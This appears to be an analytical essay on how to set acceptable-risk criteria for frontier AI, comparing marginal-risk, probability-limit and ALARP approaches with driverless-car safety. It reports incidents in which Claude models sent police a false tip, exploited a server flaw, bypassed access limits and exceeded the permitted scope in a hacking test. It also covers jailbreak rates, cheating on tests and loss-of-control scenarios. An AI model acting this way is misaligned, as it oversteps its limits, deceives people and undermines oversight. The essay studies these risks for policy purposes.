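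OpenAI's announcement gives test results for Astra but no pass mark, either for the refusals or for the whole system. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. This is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The true risk is probably much lower, because other safeguards exist partly to catch people who keep trying.

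### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Many developers assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk under some baseline. Suppose a company's rule allows a new model to raise the chance of a severe cyberattack in the coming year by at most half a percentage point. If the chance would be 2.5% with the model released, the release meets the rule only if the baseline chance is at least 2%.

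| Baseline | Chance of a severe attack under the baseline | Increase from the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1.0% | 1.5 points | Fails |
| The company's previous model | 2.0% | 0.5 points | Passes |
| A rival's model already on sale | 2.4% | 0.1 points | Passes easily |

The model and the danger are the same in every row. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers use all of these kinds of baseline, and sometimes human performance.

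There is a good argument for considering what rivals already offer when deciding whether to release a model. If criminals can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding one protects hardly anyone and denies defenders a useful tool. OpenAI accepts a limited version of this argument. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would slow the competitive weakening of safeguards, but they still let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

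Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model is allowed to raise the risk by up to a tenth of its previous level, a 1% annual chance of a severe attack can grow to 2.1% after eight releases and nearly 11% after 25. Every release would pass the test, even though nobody had decided that 11% was acceptable. *Open Problems* warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

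Like marginal-risk criteria, positive risk balance (PRB) relies on a baseline, but it requires harm to fall. A driverless car replaces a human driver, so the crashes it avoids count in its favour. An AI model that can write cyberattacks does not replace the attackers, so it usually adds to the existing risk. Marginal-risk criteria are closer to the railway principle GAMAB, which also compares each new system with existing ones. But GAMAB permits no increase in risk, whereas a rule that permits a small increase each time lets risk climb with successive systems.

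Fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with the biological tools of 2021, keeps it from rising. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, because testers have to work out what a novice could have done with those tools, while both attackers and defenders have moved on.

### Proposals for probability limits

A more direct method is to state how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds too. The same year, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies set explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm and use those limits to choose their capability thresholds. For now, companies would base most decisions on the capability thresholds because these are easier to test.

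The most detailed later guidance is *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from a research centre at Berkeley. It advises companies and governments to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, compare the result with a suitable base case, and leave a margin of safety. The harms include discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The paper sets no definitive probabilities and calls for companies, governments and others to settle the limits together.

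The main objection to probability limits is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities. Raman and colleagues concede much of this, writing that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and experts' estimates for a model run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The limit falls inside that range, so the estimates alone cannot show whether the model meets it.

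Raman and colleagues reply that thresholds should be "good, not perfect" and should err on the side of safety. In the example, that would mean refusing the model until someone showed that even the pessimistic estimate was below 1 in 10,000. This rule is clear, but it could block a useful model for years merely because experts disagree. A better reply is that a company that releases the model has accepted some probability of catastrophe, whether or not it states a limit. If it never states one, outsiders cannot object to the limit or notice when it changes.

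For some harms, estimation has begun. *Open Problems* describes a method that splits an attack into steps, estimates each step without AI, and then uses test results to judge how much AI changes it. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. With invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year on small firms, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly damage is $10 million:

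100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million

If AI lets ransomware groups attempt twice as many attacks and raises their success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $30 million. This calculation shows where a safeguard would help most, but errors in its inputs multiply. If the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost per successful attack could each be twice as high as assumed, the damage could be eight times as high. Ransomware is common enough to provide some data for these estimates, but nobody has a record of AI systems escaping human control.

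### What companies have committed to

By December 2025, twelve companies had published rules of this kind, usually called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

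No framework expressed the acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. Some specified only one of the two. xAI, for example, specified a severity of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of misuse, but not how likely such an event may be. None set a measurable target for the safeguards on a released model, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them. Many promises also contained phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken them.

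The scores measure companies' written commitments, not whether they keep them or how safe their models are. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, based its criteria on a risk management framework it had helped to develop, and it also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment scored Google DeepMind much higher than Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The gaps that every company shared are therefore more informative than the ranking.

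*Open Problems*, from April 2026, reports some of the same gaps. Some companies treat reaching a threshold as a signal to stop, while others treat reaching a similar one as a signal to add safeguards. Companies often leave out safety margins. They also judge risks one at a time and seldom explain how to combine them. If a model had five independent risks with a 0.8% chance each, all of them would pass a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one harm would be almost 4%.

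It is also unclear whether safety cases can fill these gaps. Some developers have begun to use them for particular risks, and *Open Problems* asks whether they suit a technology that changes so fast. A safety case that addresses every known hazard may give false confidence when the serious hazards are still unknown. The problem starts before release, because companies often use their most advanced models internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

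### Competition between states

Some critics object to who sets the limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for lowering safety standards, above all in military uses of AI. The paper notes that Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed inferring acceptable risk from everyday life, did so during a real arms race. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. He thought experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let society decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is tolerable.

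They also accuse developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets an existing target for a particular use. They complain that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the target. Established standards for protective systems have four levels, and a system at the highest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A safeguard that failed 8.5% of the time would reach only the lowest level. The comparison is hard on Astra, because its testers chose requests designed to get through and its refusals are only one layer of protection, but it shows how much the two fields' standards differ.

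The argument about who should decide is persuasive, but it is harder to show that competition has lowered the thresholds for AI, because governments had never agreed on any. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger case where AI is used in a field that already has limits, such as weapons or power stations, but is not held to them. Companies also sometimes resist competitive pressure, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risk against their competitors', so pressure on one company could weaken the standards of the rest.

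### The EU Code and the White House accord

European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *Open Problems* reports that the Code requires signatories to define criteria for accepting risk and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for capability gains after testing, tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, and people getting around safeguards. For example, if a model would become dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and better tools might later add 15 points, the developer should act when the model reaches 65.

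If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it, and it must give its reasons when it decides to go ahead. But the Code does not set an acceptable probability of harm, and it even lets companies express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". European law therefore leaves AI developers about as much freedom as the standard UL 4600 leaves carmakers, who also define what "safe" means. California likewise requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less and in vaguer terms, because vague promises are harder to break.

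The United States has a newer, voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards are published, it is unclear whether the auditors will check risk against a limit or only check that each company has followed its own procedures.

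### "Always" and "never"

Absolute language is common in AI policy, as it is in road safety. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the prime minister's office. This goal doesn't specify what a developer has to do, and no test could show that people will keep control of every future system. Burnham's proposed agreement would also cover the disclosure of incidents and independent checks, which could become rules of conduct because an inspector can find out whether a company reported an incident.

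OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is already a rule of conduct, not a prediction about whether a catastrophe will happen. A company can keep such a promise perfectly and still cause a catastrophe. The promise's value depends on how precisely OpenAI has defined the trigger and the condition for starting again. OpenAI has also said that it wants future models to be so well aligned, meaning so reliable in doing what people intend, that its monitors are never triggered. Rewarding people for meeting this goal is risky, since the easiest way to have no alarms is to make the monitors less sensitive.

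Claims about outcomes need the most evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise developers for proposing to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. Other claims of zero failures apply only to a particular test. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. OpenAI also tested models on very hard or impossible hacking tasks where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the result has the same limits as zero-failure tests of driverless cars. Even with 300 independent tests, the rule of three would allow a true rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a model with 10,000 such opportunities a day would try to cheat about 100 times.

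## How well each criterion fits different AI harms

Crash rates are a good way to judge driverless cars because road driving meets five conditions.

- Many similar trials: a fleet drives millions of miles, so its rate of common crashes soon becomes clear.
- A human benchmark: people do the same job, and governments count how often they cause harm.
- Bounded losses: one crash seldom kills more than a few people, so a regulator can learn from early service without risking a disaster.
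- Correctable faults: after a failure, the company can repair the software before it does much more harm.
- Realistic tests: the cars drive in tests much as they will in service.

None of these holds perfectly, since one bad update can affect a whole fleet and a new city may differ from the last. But they hold well enough for regulators to learn from experience. The table shows how well they hold for three kinds of AI harm. Everyday errors are mistakes by agents, which carry out tasks such as ordering goods or editing files, and by advisers, which answer questions about law, money or health. Misuse is when a model helps someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Loss of control is when AI systems pursue aims nobody chose and people can no longer stop them.

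| Condition | Everyday errors | Misuse for mass harm | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar trials | Yes, with huge numbers of tasks | Many requests for help, very few attacks | No |
| Human benchmark | Usually, from professionals | A short history of attacks without AI | None |
| Bounded losses | Mostly | No, possibly millions of deaths | No, possibly everyone |
| Correctable faults | Yes, if somebody notices | Only before the next attack, and not in downloaded models | Perhaps never |
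| Realistic tests | Largely | For safeguards, but not for attacks | Poor |

If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, the results are weaker evidence about any of these harms. Raman and colleagues count such "evaluation deception" among the risks they consider intolerable.

### Everyday errors, task by task

Serious errors per task is the natural measure for an AI adviser. Suppose tax professionals make a serious error in 2% of cases. A regulator gives an AI adviser 1,000 similar cases, and experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The AI passes if it makes no more than 12 serious errors. If its true error rate were also 2%, it would pass less than 5% of the time. If its true rate were 1%, it would pass about 79% of the time. A team of experts could mark 1,000 cases in a few weeks, whereas proving that a fleet of self-driving cars has half the human death rate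 takes about 1.8 billion miles of driving.

Professionals can ask the client a question, consult a colleague or turn the case down, so a fair comparison should let the AI do the same. It should also weight errors by severity, because a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong filing date. Many people who use an AI adviser could not afford a professional. For them, the right benchmark is what they would have done without any advice.

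A car company can restrict its fleet to city streets, but a general-purpose model has no comparable natural limit on its use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Passing a test on tax questions is therefore no evidence of how the model will behave as an agent that can also file the return and pay the bill.

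Shared faults cause a subtler problem. Suppose the 1,000 cases cover 50 topics, with 20 cases on each. If the AI misunderstands a topic, it may get many of those 20 cases wrong together. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of cases per topic, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a topic are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the system gets every case on a topic right or every case wrong). With ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 cases give about as much information as 95 independent ones. The regulator should therefore test more topics, since extra cases on the same 50 topics would add little.

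In service, an AI that misreads a new tax rule will give the same wrong answer to every client the rule affects. Some human advisers will misread it too, but their clients can get a second opinion from another adviser, whereas a second opinion from the same model is worth very little. Total harm can also rise while the error rate falls if people use the AI for many more tasks, as it can when cheap robotaxis encourage more travel.

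### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The form's filter marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later.

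This is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

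The false tip would count for little in a risk balance, because it injured no one and caused the police little trouble, but it does badly under the other criteria. A person who invented a witness statement in a murder case would be to blame even if the police ignored it, so the behaviour looks like an unreasonable risk. It probably fails ALARP as well. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Adding one more line to them would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented the tip.

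Everyday errors are easier to accept when companies can correct them. In response to its errors, Anthropic began changing its training, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. But someone has to notice a fault before it can be corrected, and one that goes unnoticed for twelve weeks can recur many times. Removing web access also makes the tests less like real use, so developers need realistic copies of sites such as online police forms. Otherwise, an agent will encounter its first one in service.

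To turn cases like these into a rate, a regulator must know how often the models had the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this matters. It describes four incidents, more serious than these, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found only the four incidents at that level of severity.

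| Incidents and records | Apparent rate |
|---|---|
| 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The lowest rate is the least informative, because Anthropic deliberately included many runs that had little to do with hacking. The four incidents also weren't independent. They all happened in tests from one outside partner, whose misconfigured setup gave the models internet access when they had been told they had none. It may be fairer to count the misconfiguration as one failure than to count four.

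Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a far higher rate in a different setup. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, on a hacking exercise, the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 10% to 36%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave, but strong evidence that the behaviour is not a fluke under those conditions.

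### Misuse: testing the safeguard but not the attack

Mass harm from misuse requires someone who wants to cause it, a model that helps, and an attack that succeeds. Developers can run large numbers of trials only on the model. If its safeguards block all of 3,000 independent attempts to get help with a weapon, the rule of three supports the claim that their failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Attackers' attempts, however, are not like random trials, because attackers keep trying until something works and may then tell others. One published method of getting past the safeguards could raise their success rate from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 100% until the company blocks it, so the speed of repair matters as much as the failure rate. If people find four such methods a year and the company takes three days to block each, attackers can get past the safeguards for 12 days a year, compared with half a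 day if each block takes three hours.

The tests also cover only the kinds of misuse somebody thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A benchmark for successful attacks is harder to find. If there had been one attack of a certain kind in the past 50 years, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate would run from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9. That range is too wide for anyone to tell from the attack record whether AI had doubled the danger. Regulators can still set a numerical target for the safeguards, as long as they don't mistake it for a limit on the number of attacks.

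The condition about correcting faults depends on how the company releases the model. A company can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The evidence for a downloadable model therefore has to be good enough before release.

### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

Suppose AI systems have a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's added risk of death is then one in a million a year, which is the boundary of what Britain's HSE considers broadly acceptable. Yet among 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year:

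8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000

Almost every year would have no deaths, and the exception would have 8 billion, so an average of 8,000 describes neither outcome. A long run of years without deaths would provide almost no evidence about that average.

HSE's criterion for societal risk is far stricter than its limit for individuals when applied to an event that would kill everyone. Scaled in proportion from 50 deaths to 8 billion, it would allow such an event only once in 800 billion years. An annual chance of one in a million is 800,000 times higher than that. HSE never meant the criterion for events on this scale, but the gap shows why a harm that would reach everyone at once needs more than a limit on individual risk.

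Any limit on the risk of AI systems escaping human control also has to apply to all of them together, because each system that could escape puts everyone on Earth at risk. If 20 companies each took a separate one-in-a-million annual risk, the total would be 1 in 50,000 a year. HSE can assess each chemical works separately because few people live beside more than one.

No test could confirm such a limit by counting failures. At 95% confidence, the rule of three requires about 3 million independent system-years without a catastrophe, which would take a thousand independent systems 3,000 years. Running 3 million copies of one model for a year would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same faults. A single failure could also end every trial at once, leaving nobody to record it.

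### What experts estimate

Because there is no record of past catastrophes, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the mean was 16.2%, which is much higher because some respondents gave very high numbers.

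The question had no deadline. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, roughly 500 times the one-in-a-million level. This comparison depends on the 5% figure, which nobody has measured.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance when they assumed that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, they gave 12% to dangerous capabilities and 12% to weapons and cyberattacks. The study's definition of catastrophe includes losses of $100 billion, so these numbers are not estimates of extinction.

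The individual probabilities also can't simply be combined, because the result depends on how correlated the risks are. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if one event would trigger all of them. The study did not assess this joint probability and warns that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

Better methods could make expert opinion more useful. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reviews both structured ways of questioning experts and mathematical models of how one event makes another more likely. It also calls for calibrated judgement, meaning that events an expert gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Researchers can check calibration on ordinary forecasts, such as next year's cyberattacks. But an expert who predicts those well may still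 be wrong about extinction, which has no past cases to learn from.

### Zero tolerance and the first failure

Some people conclude that no chance of extinction is acceptable, because no experience can show that the probability is tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that people must succeed on the "first critical try" at controlling a dangerously capable system, because a failure would kill everyone. Engineers made cars safer partly by studying crashes, but they could not study a failure of this kind afterward.

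Small failures could still give warning of large ones. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 did limited damage, and developers have studied those cases in detail. Such warnings help if a catastrophe would have the same causes. But there would be none if a system capable of taking control behaved well until it was sure of succeeding. Regulators should use warnings when they appear, but treat a period without them as only weak evidence of safety.

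*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares red lines for AI with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. These bans prohibit making or using particular weapons rather than requiring zero probability of harm, and inspectors can often check whether a country has complied. Nobody can show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is exactly zero, even for a fairly weak model, so a literal demand for zero risk would rule out every system.

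A ban on specific conduct avoids that problem but must define precisely what counts as a violation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that phrases like "meaningful uplift", which developers use to describe help with biological weapons, can't be enforced consistently because they include no numbers. A rule against letting a model copy itself to outside computers would be easier to check, but no list of forbidden actions will cover every way of losing control of a model.

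### Proving that an AI is safe

A proof could, in principle, give assurance before the first failure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose producing one with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

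Using a verifier to check an AI's outputs is attractive for a narrow task. If an AI controlled a chemical plant, a verifier could reject any proposed settings that might raise the pressure above a limit, because engineers already have good equations for pressure. They have no comparable equations for how an essay changes its readers or how a new molecule affects every living thing. It is just as hard to write a specification that covers everything people would regard as a catastrophe.

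In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect mathematical proofs about software to be difficult for general-purpose neural networks, since people have long doubted that such proofs are practical even for simpler programs. Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer, because a verifier can check the AI's proposed action, or a simpler program that the AI writes, without analysing the whole network. Better automated provers would make this check easier, but they would not show that the world model it relies on is right.

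An error in the world model can add far more risk than the proof allows. Suppose the proof limits the chance of catastrophe to one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and the omission would make the chance of catastrophe 1% a year. That possibility adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the limit in the proof. Mobileye's guarantee for driverless cars also depends on a model being right, but other drivers' braking is far easier to model than the whole world.

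### Fixed limits and layers of protection

A fixed limit could still guide design, as it does in aviation, even if no one can confirm by testing that a system meets it. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards against loss of control: training that makes the model obey, a monitor that reads its reasoning, and a system that shuts the model down. If each fails once in 100 dangerous situations and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million. But if 1% of the training failures also defeat the other two safeguards, all three will fail together about once in 10,000. Such shared failures could happen if the monitor were a copy of the model it watches.

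The calculation gives the developer a reason to build safeguards that do not share weaknesses. It also exposes claims that cannot be right, such as claiming a one-in-a-million risk for a system whose only safeguard fails 1% of the time in situations that arise every day.

A limit can also encourage wishful estimates. When nobody can measure the risk, a company that has to show it is below one in a million may adjust its assumptions until the estimate is low enough. Outside review would reduce this danger, but reviewers need a stated limit to check against. Stelling and colleagues found that one developer's safety framework had no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues the wrong aims.

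### ALARP and the option of not building

Feakins and colleagues apply ALARP to harms on this scale. They start from the problem that an existential catastrophe would appear infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of one would seem to outweigh everything else. They think ALARP eases this problem, because a developer might choose to deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would grossly exceed the benefit.

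ALARP cannot do this alone. If the harm really is infinite, no finite cost is ever disproportionate to reducing it, and the developer can never stop. Somebody must first give the catastrophe a finite value, and even then the sums are enormous. Suppose a safeguard lowers the annual chance of killing everyone from two in a million to one in a million. At the American value of $13 million per death averted and a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to pay for it unless it cost more than $312 billion a year:

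8,000 × $13 million × 3 = $312 billion

Such a rule would require almost any measure that worked. But nobody knows whether a given monitor lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, by one in a hundred, or not at all. When British companies cannot calculate a benefit, they usually follow established good practice. But Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the settled standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

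They do suggest a better way for developers to gather evidence. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence that they are safe. Likewise, an AI developer should consider hazards before choosing a design, for example by asking whether a new type of model would reason in ways people cannot read. The developer can then apply ALARP while a safer design is still easy to adopt.

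This raises the question of whether "reasonably practicable" measures include not building the system. Feakins and colleagues do not settle it, although they say that the first line of defence is to eliminate a hazard where possible. The court in *Edwards* asked whether the owner should have secured the mine road, and assumed that people would mine coal. British nuclear law treats the question of whether to build separately. The government must decide that the benefits of a new type of reactor outweigh its harm to health before regulators consider how to make each plant safe.

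AI has no equivalent of that first decision, so a developer could satisfy ALARP by making a reckless project slightly safer. A year's delay, a smaller model or a tool that does only one job can reasonably count as practicable measures, since each reduces risk at a cost that someone can estimate. The decision whether to build at all fits better under HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, which applies whatever the benefits. A risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is the researchers' median answer spread over a century, would be five times that limit, so ALARP would not apply.

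### When no human does the same thing

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of safety for AI in critical uses. They argue that AI fails in distinctly and unpredictably different ways from humans, and that safety concerns the harm or failures that arise while a system attempts its task, not the task itself. For instance, an AI that reads scans more accurately than doctors could still miss every tumour of one unusual shape.

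This is a good reason to check individual hazards, but it doesn't justify ignoring how often professionals make mistakes. If doctors miss 10% of tumours and an AI misses 5%, patients have a strong interest in knowing that. For everyday errors, a regulator can require the AI to make fewer in total than professionals do, and also require a search for new kinds of failure.

Loss of control has no human equivalent. One possible substitute is the risk of human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three puts that risk below about 1 in 100,000 a year. This is only a rough guide, because if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to make the estimate. It is also a questionable benchmark, because a company isn't entitled to add a risk just because people already face one of the same size that they cannot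 prevent.

AI could conceivably achieve a positive risk balance if it reduces other dangers, for instance by stopping pandemics, by more than the danger it adds. Regulators would have to guess both amounts, whereas with autonomous cars they can at least count the deaths caused by human drivers.

### The cost of delay, and who consents

Caution costs lives too if it delays useful technology, as Kalra and Groves argued about cars. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths. Each year of delay would then cost 600,000 lives. Counting only expected deaths among people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than about 1 in 13,000:

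600,000 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 1 in 13,000

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 270. People who expect enormous benefits and little gain in safety from waiting can therefore make a serious case for speed. Delay might even raise the risk if a less careful developer took the lead.

The arithmetic leaves out two considerations that favour caution. First, extinction would also prevent every future life, while a delayed cure would still reach later patients. Second, adding up expected deaths is a choice about values. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Chauncey Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces mainly count the total harm to society, while democracies also consider how heavily the harm falls on each individual.

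The case against delay is much stronger for everyday errors. An AI legal adviser with half the error rate of professionals helps people now, and its developer can correct its mistakes. Withholding it because a different, far more capable system might escape control would deny people that help for little gain in safety.

The two kinds of harm also differ in who can refuse the risk. Someone who distrusts an AI adviser can often go elsewhere, although the Philadelphia police had no say in receiving a false tip, but nobody can opt out of extinction. In ALARP's terms, the developer is the "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but almost all the people who would die are outsiders. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers, among others, need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but their list does not mention the general public.

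Even a democratic government could speak for only some of the people at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a US regulator accepted a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone, about 7,700 of the 8,000 expected deaths would be in other countries. Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because one person's refusal could deny treatment to millions of sick people who would gladly take the risk. An international agreement on a limit would be a more workable way to get consent, although people in countries without free elections would still have little say.
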